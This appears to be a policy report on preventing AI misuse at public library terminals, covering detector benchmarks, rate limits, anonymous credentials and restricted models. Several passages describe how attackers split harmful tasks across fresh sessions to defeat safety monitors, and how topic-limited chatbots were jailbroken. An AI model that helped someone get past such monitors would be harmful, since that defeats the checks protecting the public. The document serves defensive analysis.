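| Word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a filtering model | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cluster monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.73% |
| Model that compares requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.04% |
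| Model that judges a list of what users asked for | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.56% |
| Exact knowledge of every part | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | 25.49% |

No policy stopped many attacks while staying within both caps. On the unseen tasks, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded against every policy that met the caps. In a retry test with many harmless matches, every attack succeeded by the second attempt.

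Badly chosen thresholds explain only part of this. Even with thresholds set directly on the unseen tasks, the best detector let 96.3 per cent of attacks succeed at the 1 per cent cap and 60.3 per cent at a 10 per cent cap.

The last policy in the table used the researchers' record of which part each request provided, which no real detector would have. When it combined everyone's requests in one list, it stopped every attack but blocked about a quarter of the matched harmless requests on the unseen tasks. When it kept a separate list for each group, an attacker who used a new identity for every request always succeeded. A hypothetical detector that was also told who would pool the answers could stop every attack without blocking any harmless users.

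The real detectors could often identify requests that provided a relevant part, but not which of them came from an attacker. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the unseen tasks, the median detector blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as the matched harmless ones.

In another test, set up to give detectors a fair chance, attackers succeeded on the first attempt 8.75 per cent of the time on average against the word-pattern detector, and never against the detector that matched requests to known parts. After one retry, they beat both detectors almost 99 per cent of the time.

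### The retest of TwinGate and the cluster monitor

TwinGate and the cluster monitor did far worse in the retest than in their original tests. Sun and colleagues had reported a recall above 76 per cent for TwinGate, but in the retest no setting blocked any attacks while meeting both caps. Settings that met only the cap on matched requests blocked 43 to 63 per cent of ordinary requests.

The retest put TwinGate at a disadvantage. The adapted version read only the first 64 tokens of each request, while the median request had more than 1,300. For the matched harmless requests, about half of those 64 tokens were the shared opening. Repairing these faults made TwinGate better at recognising relevant requests. But nearly every request for part of a harmful task then looked almost identical to an earlier one, so no threshold within the caps could block any of them. The researchers used the public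 version without retraining it, and a version trained on long programming requests might do better.

The test of the cluster monitor is even less direct. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to examine conversations between users and agents. The retest used a much smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, and showed it at most 400 characters of each request. When the researchers removed the shared opening, this model gave the same score to 2,529 of 2,533 requests. It was evidently too weak for the task, so we can learn little from the result about how the original monitor would have performed.

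The harmless traffic also differed. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, and probably few of those tasks needed the same parts as the attacks. Their good results are compatible with the poor ones here, because a monitor may be able to pick out cyberattacks from unrelated work but still fail to tell an attacker from a student who asks for the same piece of code.

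### How far the result applies

The theorems and experiments cover only decomposition in which the service would normally answer every part. A session classifier can block a plain request for a weapon, or an essential part that is suspicious in itself, without identifying the user. The limit therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that such classifiers stop direct requests and many jailbreaks.

Real attackers may also split their tasks less cleanly than the theorems assume. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened a new ChatGPT account for each conversation, asked for one small improvement to the code and then abandoned the account. OpenAI still detected and banned the accounts. Some of the requests were suspicious on their own, such as one for a way to make Windows' built-in antivirus ignore certain files.

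The experiments used synthetic programming tasks, and the results could differ for fraud or biology. Detection also depends on how many harmless users want the same parts. With only one harmless match for each attack request, two detectors held attackers' success rate on one attempt to 40 and 65 per cent, but it rose to 84 and 100 per cent with five attempts. A library that runs its own local model may have traffic this sparse, but a large provider won't.

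Nobody has measured how often people split harmful tasks across sessions in practice. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) shows that the method can work but does not estimate how common it is, because that would require private chat logs.

The burden on harmless users also looks different when measured over all traffic. In one simulated stream, 0.061 per cent of harmless requests were for the guarded parts. The detector with exact knowledge could stop every one-attempt attack in that stream by blocking 0.0155 per cent of harmless requests. At the example library, that would be one or two requests a day, compared with about five false flags from the best exchange classifier system. In another stream, 4.99 per cent of harmless requests were for the guarded parts, and the detector would block about 127 harmless requests a day.

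Neither share comes from real traffic, and both calculations obscure who would lose out. About one in four harmless requests for the guarded parts would fail. That might be acceptable when the part is a rare piece of exploit code, but not when it is a common programming exercise.

### When a retry takes a trip

Sun and colleagues conclude that effective protection needs either reliable links between identities or a real burden on creating new identities and retrying. The burden helps by keeping *R* small. They didn't study public terminals, so treating travel and queues as such a burden is an inference.

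New online identities are cheap. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, people no longer need to verify a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT. Where a service does require a number, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average black-market prices of $0.26 per verification in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. Sixteen new identities would cost about $4 at the American price.

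At a library, each new session takes time, but one trip may cover several sessions. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyse a similar problem with phone numbers that each support several accounts. They estimate that pricing every account as if it needed its own number overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Their formula suits library visits by analogy. If a trip takes *K* minutes and allows *m* sessions, and each session adds a wait of *c* minutes, the time needed to start *g* sessions is

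*K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*,

where ⌈*g*/*m*⌉ is the number of trips, rounded up. Suppose the return journey takes an hour and the wait for a terminal is ten minutes. Sixteen sessions take almost 19 hours if the library allows one per trip, but less than seven hours if it allows four. A longer queue would slow the attacker at every session, but harmless visitors would have to wait too.

The attacker could also do the trial and error outside the library. In the experiments on unseen tasks, the learning attacker had 2,048 allow-or-block decisions to practise on. At one decision per library session and one session a day, collecting that many would take more than five years. But if the provider uses the same detector for ordinary accounts, the attacker can practise online and bring only the successful wording to the library.

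Travel adds little protection if the detector rarely blocks anything. In the retry test with many harmless matches, attacks on unseen tasks needed about 3.5 requests on average against the detectors that met the caps, even with a new identity for each request. At four sessions per trip, an attacker would typically need one trip of less than two hours, plus the time at the terminal.

Tripping the detector would slow attackers more if the detector were close to the ideal one, but even then it could only reduce the number of attempts. If an attacker has one attempt, every visitor is a newcomer and the detector blocks 1 per cent of matched harmless requests, even the best possible detector would let 94 per cent of these attacks succeed. To stop half of them, it would have to block almost 9 per cent of the matched harmless requests, unless the library or provider found a way to link a visitor's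 sessions.

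## Time limits, address blocks and anonymous credentials

Libraries already connect a visitor's sessions to share out computer time. At Boston Public Library, people need a library card or a visitor pass to sign up for a computer. They get two hours a day, which extends automatically to as much as four if nobody is waiting. The library deletes their files and browsing history when they sign out, and logs only when each session started and ended.

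At the example library's pace of 20 requests an hour, a user can send 40 requests in two hours or 80 in four. The paid attackers who tested Anthropic's classifiers sent about 114 an hour, which would be 228 in two hours or 456 in four. Someone making 1,000 attempts would need 25 days at the slower pace and two hours a day, but only three days at the faster pace with the full extension to four hours. Neither limit hinders someone who has split a harmful task into seven requests, because sending them takes about 20 minutes even at the slower pace.

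A visitor who uses a script or an AI agent to send requests isn't limited by typing speed, so the venue or provider should count requests as well as minutes.

The time limit also has to apply to each visitor across all terminals. If each terminal has its own timer, a visitor can move to the next seat and start again. Comprise Technologies' *Smart Guest Solution*, a browser extension for library Chromebooks, covers the desktop until the visitor enters a card number and PIN. It checks the card against the library's records and logs the visitor off when the time runs out. The library links the visitor's sessions only to add up minutes, and a chatbot's provider sees none of this information.

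### Blocking the building's address

A provider that can't tell visitors apart can still block or slow the network address they share. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed measured how such rules affect people on shared addresses. Both work at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. They studied internet providers that put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address, and trained a classifier to recognise those addresses.

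Traffic from the shared addresses was no more automated than other traffic. At the median address of each kind, just under 5 per cent of requests appeared to come from bots, and the mean was lower for shared addresses (7 per cent, against 13.1 per cent for the others). Yet websites limited requests from the shared addresses three times as often, probably because many people together send more requests than one person, and a per-address limit counts them all as one.

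These were carriers' networks, but the same thing would happen in a library reading room. A limit of 100 requests an hour per address is generous for one person, but the example library sends about 1,000 an hour. It would reach the limit in six minutes, and its visitors would have to wait 54 minutes for the next hour's allowance. Blocking the address for a day after one attack would prevent about 1,000 sessions, while the attacker could go to another branch.

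Wikipedia has long dealt with vandalism from schools and libraries. Its administrators can choose to block an address only for people who aren't logged in, so registered editors in the same building can keep editing. An AI provider could do the same, but then the library would lose anonymous access. Giotsas and Fayed would rather have websites recognise shared addresses and set their limits accordingly. For a library, that could mean an allowance based on the number of terminals.

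### Identity checks at the door

Some governments have required public venues to record who uses their computers. India's 2011 cyber café rules, as published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, barred anyone from using a computer before proving their identity. The café had to keep a copy of the identity document for at least a year, along with the user's name, address, contact number, terminal, and login and logout times. It also had to keep browsing histories for a year, submit a monthly usage report, and tell the police about anyone suspicious.

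Acharya (2013), in *Comments on the Information Technology (Guidelines for Cyber Cafe) Rules, 2011*, accepted identity checks as a legitimate way to prevent unlawful use but objected to much of the detail. The definition of a cyber café was broad enough to include libraries. Most minors had no photo identification, so the rule would shut out those who came without an adult. Cafés also had to store copies of passports without any standard for keeping them safe, which made identity theft easier. The government had a similar concern about public phone booths. In a reply recorded by the Parliament of India, it declined to require identification there, partly because not every citizen had a photo document.

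Italy introduced a similar requirement in 2005, after the London bombings. According to EDRi's *Italy decrees data retention until 31 December 2007*, venues with three or more terminals needed a police licence and had to store their customers' traffic data. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) gives December 2011 as the end of the rule, and reports a widespread view that it had stunted public Wi-Fi because businesses didn't want the cost and trouble. After the rule ended, many libraries and businesses were unsure what the law required and went on registering users (VareseNews, 2013).

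The evidence on whether the rule reduced crime is poor. An Italian opposition politician who wanted to repeal it argued in Blitz Quotidiano that criminals could easily evade it and that it had achieved nothing against terrorism. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the interior minister, Roberto Maroni, later told parliament it had helped to foil threats from terrorists and organised crime. Neither gave figures. One traveller writing in Crikey guessed that no more than half of Italian internet cafés obeyed the law. If that is right, someone planning a crime could choose a café that didn't comply.

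An identity check at the door of an AI terminal would record who used which seat and when. That might deter some people, and it would give the police a lead after a crime. But the provider would still receive the same unlinked sessions, so its detectors would work no better.

### Codes that only the library can trace

Universities use a gentler method to give their members access to academic journals. A reader on a publisher's website chooses their university and logs in on the university's page. The university confirms to the publisher that the reader is a member, and it can send a code instead of a name. The code stays the same each time the reader returns, but each publisher gets a different one, so two publishers can't use it to compare a reader's activity. If someone downloads thousands of articles, the publisher can block that person's code and ask the library to identify them.

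A public library could do this for AI services by computing

*c* = *H*(*s*, card number, provider, month),

where *H* is a hash function, as in OpenAI's safety identifiers, and *s* is a secret key that only the library has. The key matters. If a library's card numbers vary in only eight digits, there are 100 million possibilities, and without a secret an ordinary computer could try them all until one matched.

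Such a code restores more of what accounts provide than any other method here. The provider can again combine a visitor's flags from different days, ban one visitor without shutting out the rest, and run detectors that need a stable user ID.

It also restores much of the privacy risk. The provider gets a month of one person's questions in a single record, and if that person pastes in a CV, the whole record is linked to their name. The library can work out which card a code belongs to. Boston Public Library warns its users that officials with a valid subpoena or search warrant may obtain their records, and that federal law can forbid staff to tell them. A library could limit this risk by destroying *s* at the end of each month, so that nobody could recompute the old codes from card numbers.

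### How a library can sign what it cannot read

Anonymous credentials let a person prove that they are entitled to something without revealing who they are. The cryptographer David Chaum described the idea in 1985. Its most widely used form is Privacy Pass, which began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the anonymity network Tor from endless CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains the protocol in detail. Suppose the example library used it to give every cardholder 40 tokens a day, one for each request:

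1. The visitor shows a card. The library checks that the card hasn't drawn tokens today, and notes that it now has.
2. The visitor's software picks 40 random numbers and disguises, or *blinds*, each one.
3. The library signs the blinded numbers without being able to read the originals.
4. The software removes the blinding, which leaves 40 random numbers with valid signatures. Each pair is a token.
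5. The software sends one token with each request. The provider checks the signature and looks for the number in its list of used ones. If the number is new, the model answers and the provider adds it to the list.

The third step sounds impossible, but the arithmetic is short. In the RSA version, the library publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All results are remainders after division by *n*. The signature on a number *m* is *m*ᵈ, and anyone can check it, because raising it to the power *e* gives *m* again. To blind *m*, the software picks a random *r* and sends *m* × *r*ᵉ. The library signs that and returns

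(*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r*,

and the software divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ.

With *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, the software computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. The library computes 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28. The software divides this by 2 to get 14, and the provider can confirm that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The library has seen 7 and 28, while the provider sees 5 and 14. Other values of *r* would connect the same 7 to other tokens, so the library and the provider can't link the two by combining their records.

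Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but signing with them still takes little computation. In Cloudflare's measurements, a signature took 2.69 milliseconds and the messages exchanged totalled about half a kilobyte. Signing 40 tokens for each of the example library's 1,000 daily visitors would take less than two minutes of processor time.

### What 40 tokens a day would stop

The tokens limit how many requests someone can make with one card, even with a fast script. The 1,000 attempts would take 25 days. The attacker who learned from 2,048 allow-or-block decisions would need 52 days to collect them, and the 9,600 requests of an automated jailbreak search would take 240 days.

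Smaller attacks fit easily within the daily allowance. With 40 tokens, someone who needs three answers can try for each of them 13 times. If each attempt gets through 30 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, the chance of getting all three within a day is about 97 per cent. Cutting the allowance to ten tokens lowers that chance to 28 per cent on the first day, but the person keeps any answers they already have and reaches 97 per cent after four days. Ten tokens would also run out during an average harmless visit.

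By design, the provider also cannot tell whether a visitor has returned, so the limit on detecting decomposition still applies, and the tokens only reduce the number of attempts. The provider can still connect requests within one conversation, because the model needs the earlier messages to reply sensibly, so session classifiers and monitors work as before.

The signature doesn't tie a token to a person, so four friends could pool 160 tokens a day, or a cardholder could sell theirs. One person might also hold several cards. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, points out that a rate limit only works if it is based on something scarce that an attacker can't easily copy. A physical card from Boston Public Library is fairly scarce, since adults need picture identification and proof that they live in Massachusetts. Anyone eligible who has an email address can get an eCard online in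 about five minutes. A library that wanted its tokens to slow anyone down would have to think carefully before giving them to eCard holders.

Anonymity can also fail in practice at a shared terminal. If the terminal does the blinding, visitors have to trust that the library's software doesn't keep a copy of the numbers. Visitors who have phones could do the blinding on those instead.

Timing can also link a card to a conversation. Suppose a card draws tokens at 2.10 and a new conversation starts from the library's address at 2.11. On average, fewer than two people start a session per minute at the example library, so anyone with both sets of logs could often guess the match. Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026) warn in *STAR* that Privacy Pass is open to this kind of matching if the organisations running it work together. The library could record only the date a card drew its tokens, and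 let people collect them at home. But an ordinary log of session times, like Boston's, would bring the problem back if it were tied to card numbers.

### Counting without 40 signatures

Newer schemes replace the batch of tokens with one credential that the visitor's software can show many times. Akama and colleagues give the general recipe. The software holds a secret key, and each time it shows the credential it computes a tag,

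*h* = PRF(*t*, *cnt* ‖ *usk*),

where *t* is the day, *cnt* is a counter, *usk* is the secret key, ‖ joins the two, and PRF is a function whose results look random to anyone without the key. It also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the provider that the tag comes from a valid credential and that the counter is below 40, without revealing the key or the counter. A visitor who uses the same count twice in a day produces the same tag twice, and the provider rejects the second. The next day all the tags change.

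Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a draft standard, lets a user present one credential a fixed number of times. In Cloudflare's tests, a server issued a credential good for 1,000 uses in 1.35 milliseconds, about 70 times faster than issuing 1,000 single-use tokens with the quicker of the two older methods. Checking each use took 0.74 milliseconds, longer than with the older methods.

Akama and colleagues consider such checks too slow for a website under a flood of traffic. Their system, STAR, moves the check into a protected area of the server's processor that the server's owner cannot read, and handles about 13,900 requests a second on each processor core. Speed is not much of an obstacle for AI services, because even a provider receiving 1,000 requests a second could check ARC credentials with less than one core, a tiny amount of computation compared with running the model.

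ARC requires the issuer and the service that checks the credential to share a private key, so the library would have to trust each provider with the means to issue credentials. With blind RSA signatures, anyone can check a token using the public key. But several providers would need a common list of used tokens, or a visitor could use the same 40 tokens at each of them. Reusing a token would also let the providers link those requests.

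### Blocking someone nobody can name

If a visitor uses one of the 40 tokens to ask for help with a weapon, the provider can refuse that request but can't cancel the other 39. The library doesn't know who asked, so it signs 40 more the next morning. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), which uses ARC to let automated agents authenticate to websites, acknowledges this limit. It supports a rate limit for each client but not a list of banned clients.

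Nymble, an older research system, solves the problem by dividing what is known between two authorities. The first knows who the person is and issues a pseudonym. The second sees only the pseudonym and issues a series of tickets for the day, one for each short period. The tickets look unrelated, but each comes from a secret seed, and each seed produces the next:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ), ticketₜ = *g*(*s*ₜ).

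If someone misuses a service, the service sends their ticket to the second authority and gets back the seed for the next period. It can then compute and refuse that person's remaining tickets for the day. It can't work out their earlier tickets, because nobody can run *f* or *g* backwards, and it never learns their name. Everyone starts afresh at the end of the day.

The example library could act as the first authority and a library consortium as the second. Visitors would have to trust them not to collude. Akama and colleagues note that authorities that collude with the service can identify users completely.

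Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), another draft standard, need no second authority. The credential holds a hidden balance. For each request, the provider checks only that the balance is high enough, then deducts credits and issues an updated credential. Suppose a visitor gets 40 credits a day, and the provider deducts one for an ordinary request and ten for a flagged one. A harmless visitor who makes ten requests, one of them falsely flagged, still has 21 credits left. An attacker whose requests are flagged half the time uses 5.5 credits per request on average and runs out after about seven attempts, so 1,000 attempts take nearly 140 days instead of 25. An attacker whose requests are never flagged would still need only 25 days.

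The provider can shut a visitor out entirely by not returning an updated credential. This works only until the library issues the visitor a new one, so a month-long block requires credentials that last a month. The terminal's reset would erase them, so visitors would have to carry them on a phone or memory stick, and some would lose them. If the library replaced lost credentials, banned visitors could get new ones by claiming to have lost theirs. If it didn't, visitors who had really lost theirs would be locked out as if banned.

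### Deposits for anonymous AI requests

*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes a system for paid AI services. A user deposits money in a blockchain contract and can then send requests that the provider cannot link to the payer or to each other. In the paper's example, $100 in digital currency pays for 500 queries.

Cheating reveals the cheat's secret key. Each request uses a numbered ticket, and the software must send a point on a line,

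*y* = *k* + *ax*,

where *k* is the user's secret key, *a* depends on the ticket and *x* on the message. One point reveals nothing about *k*, because infinitely many lines pass through it. Using the same ticket for a second message gives the provider a second point on the same line. If the points are (2, 13) and (5, 22), the slope is 3 and the key is 7. (The real calculation uses remainders, as with RSA.) Anyone who has the key can claim the deposit.

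If a user misuses the model, for example by requesting weapon instructions, the provider can destroy the user's second deposit. The provider can't keep the deposit, so it gains no money by accusing innocent users. The contract publicly records each destroyed deposit without the user's name, so outsiders can see how often a provider destroys them.

In a reply to the proposal, Omar Espejel, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, argued that a provider could still group requests by their length, timing and other traces of how the model processed them. Another commenter thought the prompts themselves would reveal users' identities over time. Both problems affect every scheme in which the provider reads the text.

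Deposits also work poorly in a library. Many people use public computers because they have little money, so they could hardly afford a deposit. If the library paid it for them, someone who misused the model would lose nothing, and a few false flags could cost the library a lot of money.

### What is in use and what is on paper

Privacy Pass is the only one of these schemes in wide use. Mozilla gives Apple's Private Relay and Private Cloud Compute, Chrome's IP address protection and the search engine Kagi as examples. Private Cloud Compute runs AI models for Apple's devices, so at least one large AI service already accepts users through Privacy Pass. Mozilla attributes these successes partly to the small number of parties, which agreed beforehand on who would issue tokens and who would accept them. A library consortium and one AI provider could make a similar agreement.

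An open system in which any website can vouch for its users is harder to build. In May 2026, Mozilla, Cloudflare, Chrome and others began to sketch one called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). An *anchor*, such as a company with paying subscribers, vouches for a person. A *moderator* accepts this and issues the person a credential with an adjustable balance, without learning which anchor vouched for them. A library could presumably be an anchor. Hiding the anchor would keep websites from learning that someone depends on a library for access, but it also means the moderator must give everyone the same starting balance, based on the least reliable anchor it accepts.

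| Scheme | How it limits use | Can it block a misuser? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens | Fixed number of single-use tokens | No | In use at Apple, Chrome and Kagi |
| Nymble | One ticket per time period | Yes, until the period of tickets ends | Research system |
| ARC | Fixed number of uses from one credential | No | Draft standard, with test code |
| ACT | Adjustable hidden balance | Yes, until the person gets a new credential | Draft standard, with a demonstration |
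| STAR | Fixed number of uses per period | No | Prototype |
| PACT | Adjustable hidden balance | Yes, by the same method as ACT | Design |
| Crapis and Buterin's credits | Paid requests, up to the deposit | Destroys a deposit | Proposal, with a partial demonstration |

The evidence for all of them covers speed and mathematical security, but not how much misuse of an AI model they prevent, in libraries or elsewhere.

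### Visitors without a card

Travellers, people without a fixed address and people who are afraid to show identification may have no card to draw tokens with. Boston's visitor passes and Libki's printed slips suggest that staff could hand out slips that each carry some tokens. The slips should use the same signing key as the cards, because a separate key would let the provider tell which requests came from people without a card.

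If anyone can get a slip worth 40 tokens by asking, and get another an hour later at a different desk, the limit on cards does little to stop an attacker, who will choose whichever route is easier. Staff might recognise someone who comes back, but not across branches or shifts. A library could reduce each slip to, say, ten tokens, but the average harmless visit uses all ten. Many guests would run out partway through a job application, while an attacker with a task in seven parts would finish with three tokens left.

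## Restricting what a model can do at a venue

Someone who needs only a few answers can stay within almost any daily allowance, so a library may also want to limit what those answers can contain. *Venue gating* means setting which models, tools and topics are available based on where people use them. It needs no information about the visitor and applies equally on a first and a twentieth visit. But it restricts everyone at the venue, including people who have no other way to use the internet.

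### Four controls

The choice of model limits how much help anyone can get. Providers usually assign models by type of account. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, people with free accounts have used GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats since October 2026, while most paying customers have used GPT-6 Sol. Organisations with Enterprise or Edu workspaces, which are shared accounts with an administrator, can also control access to some models by role. A library with such a workspace could create a role for its public terminals that excludes the newest models. OpenAI's servers enforce the restriction, so visitors can't get a stronger model by changing something in the browser.

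Tools let a model do more than write text. To use one, the model writes a structured request, such as a search query or a program to run, and separate software carries it out. The software's operator can remove a tool by making the software reject requests for it. A jailbreak may still get the model to request the tool, but the software will reject the request.

Removing a tool often slows people down without stopping them. A model that can't run code can still write it, and a visitor can copy the program to a laptop. The visitor then loses the automatic cycle in which the model runs the program, reads the error and fixes it. A visitor can also replace web access by pasting in pages from another tab. A science agent's work is much harder to do by hand, because the agent may carry out dozens of searches and analyses in a row.

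Providers block topics mainly with classifiers, and give organisations only coarse control over them. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the model more cautious about gore, dangerous challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and unhealthy dieting. Some workspaces, including those for education, can apply such safeguards to all their members. The setting is meant to keep content suitable for young people, and its listed topics do not include weapons or cyberattacks. A change may apply only to new conversations, so staff who switch the setting on for a child may need to start a new one. An intermediary that runs its own chat interface could add a classifier for other topics.

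The last control is to narrow the model's job. A developer can use instructions, a limited set of data and restrictions on the form of answers to build an assistant that only finds books or checks a company's code.

| Control | Who sets it | What enforces it | What a visitor may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider; workspace owner; venue, if it runs the model | The servers that receive the request | Ask the permitted model for harmful help |
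| Tools | Provider, workspace owner or operator of the interface | The software that carries out tool requests | Copy code or text to another device |
| Topics | Mostly the provider; partly the workspace owner or intermediary | Classifiers and the model's training | Reword the request or split it up |
| Job | Developer of the assistant, with the venue | Instructions, data sources and the form of answers | Exploit gaps in the instructions |

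### Settings for a whole building

Libraries can already lock Google's SafeSearch, which filters explicit search results, for every device on their network. A browser looks up Google's address on a name server before it opens the site, and the library sets its name server to return an address where SafeSearch is always on. Google does the filtering, so the library never has to decrypt the traffic. A visitor can get around the lock with a different name server or a virtual private network (VPN). The library can prevent both on its own terminals, but not on a phone that uses mobile data.

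A name server can also block a chatbot completely, but it can't block a single topic, because questions about homework and malware go to the same address in encrypted form. Blocking a topic would require the provider to cooperate, as Google does. An AI company could offer a second address with stricter rules, or apply those rules to network addresses that libraries register.

The browser on the terminal offers finer control, because the library's software can read each page's address before encryption. For example, the software could allow ChatGPT but block its login page. This would keep visitors from leaving a personal account open, but they would lose access to their saved work, and OpenAI would lose the account histories that make bans useful.

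### ChatGPT without an account

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024. In *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024), it announced extra safeguards for them, "such as blocking prompts and generations in a wider range of categories". It didn't list the categories, as Willison noted at the time. The model, GPT-3.5, is now long out of date, but the launch is still a close precedent for venue gating because OpenAI placed tighter limits on users it knew less about.

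By mid-2026 the rules had become clearer, except for the restrictions on content. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, people who aren't logged in can have one conversation at a time, and lose access to it when they start another. This logged-out service isn't available in Europe outside the United Kingdom, so a library in Berlin can't offer it.

OpenAI uses these conversations to train its models by default. Users can opt out, but the setting is tied to the browser and resets when someone clears the cookies. A shared terminal clears them after every visitor, so each new visitor has to opt out unless the library's software does so automatically.

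The same help article doesn't list a message limit, model or blocked categories for logged-out users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, free accounts have unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse, and separate limits for image creation, file uploads and data analysis. The FAQ lists the model as GPT-5.6 Luna, but the release notes list GPT-6 Luna. Neither document indicates that logged-out visitors get the same model or limits. OpenAI was still adding features for these visitors in April 2026, when it introduced "Fast answers", which gives quick replies to general factual questions.

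A library could test how restrictive ChatGPT is by writing 300 harmless questions about medicines, chemistry and computer security and asking each one both logged out and from a free account. If ChatGPT answered all 300 when logged out, the library could be 95 per cent confident that the true refusal rate for similar questions was below 1 per cent. If ChatGPT refused some questions only when logged out, stricter safeguards would be a likely reason, though logged-out users might also be getting a different model. The library would have to repeat the test whenever OpenAI changed the model.

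Limiting visitors to one conversation at a time does little against decomposition. A visitor can copy an answer into a document and start a new chat. Sending each part of a task to a fresh session was the most successful method in Isak and Dressman's tests. OpenAI could still connect the chats through a browser cookie until the terminal resets.

Age safeguards also depend on accounts. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system uses signals linked to an account, such as general topics, times of use and how long the account has existed. If it predicts that the user may be under 18, it turns on teen protections. A logged-out visitor at a freshly reset terminal has almost no such history, and OpenAI doesn't describe any separate age check for these users. Children and adults at these terminals may therefore get the same safeguards.

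Age prediction can also fail when visitors share a personal account that belongs to the library. If schoolchildren use it every afternoon, the system may turn on teen protections for the adults who use it in the morning. A staff member could remove these protections by verifying their own age with a selfie or an identity document, but OpenAI would then stop predicting the account's age, and the children would get the adult version. A workspace-wide setting is more predictable, but it also treats adults and children alike unless the library gives them separate terminals or roles.

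### One model with two sets of permissions

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in those two fields can apply for Mythos. Because the restriction is by topic, Fable users get the full model for everything else.

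The safeguards seem to reduce performance very little in ordinary scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents. For rediscovering known software flaws, it reports only the Mythos score, 89.6 per cent, because Fable's safeguards intervene in such tasks.

Anthropic sends most flagged Fable requests about attack techniques to Claude Opus 4.8, and most flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Both weaker models have their own safeguards, so they may also refuse.

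A topic limit will always catch some harmless questions. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure medicine that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Similarly, makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. A student could get a full answer about how captopril was discovered but might get the weaker model when asking how to isolate the toxins.

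A public library is unlikely to get the less restricted version for its visitors. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes three levels of access for security work, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants must prove who they are, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Organisations whose main business isn't defensive security may not be eligible. A library's IT department could still apply for the lowest level, Defense Access, to protect the library's own network.

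The department couldn't pass that access to visitors, because approval covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic classes anything that lets customers write their own instructions or see the model's unedited answers as an "unconstrained product", and a public chat terminal fits that description well. As of October, organisations could express interest in offering such products but couldn't apply. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that an organisation must choose which workspaces get its verified access, so a library could give it to the IT department but not to the public terminals.

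Individuals with a paid plan can also apply for Defense Access. A visitor with this access could perhaps sign in at a library. From 15 December 2026, however, they would need a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, and many public computers don't let people plug one in.

The other special programmes are no better suited to public libraries. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for life sciences professionals. OpenAI's free research plan, the Rosalind Academic Plan, accepts applications from heads of laboratories at American universities. A library can realistically offer ordinary visitors Fable or another model with its usual safeguards.

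### An assistant with one job

A catalogue assistant is about as narrow as a library chatbot can be. Axiell's *Quria Discovery AI FAQ* describes one that searches only the library's own catalogue, which it copies every night. If a visitor asks for a funny book in Somali for a nine-year-old, the assistant turns the request into a structured search with filters for age, language and genre, then looks for matches by keyword and by meaning. Staff can add opening hours and answers to common questions.

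If a visitor asks about something else, the assistant is supposed to decline politely and steer back to the library. Axiell gives no figures on how often this works. The evidence on similar assistants is thin and fairly old, but it shows that instructions alone can fail. In December 2023, people got a California Chevrolet dealership's sales chatbot to write computer code, and one got it to agree to sell a car for a dollar. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of conversations in which users try to draw a chatbot off its assigned topic. Models trained on these conversations stayed on topic better than general models such as GPT-4 Turbo. Today's models follow instructions much better, so these results don't give a current failure rate.

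How the developer restricts the model matters more than the promise in the FAQ. If instructions are the only restriction, the model still has all its knowledge of chemistry and programming, and a jailbreak may give users access to that knowledge. A classifier that rejects unrelated requests adds a second barrier. The safest design uses the model only to fill in the search form, then displays only catalogue records and text that staff have written. Someone who took complete control of the model could make it run unusual searches, but couldn't get instructions for making a weapon unless the catalogue contained them.

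That design also removes most of what people want from AI. The assistant can't explain a book, help with a job application or translate a letter from a landlord. A library could run such an assistant on its catalogue page, where visitors expect nothing more, but it might still need a general model elsewhere.

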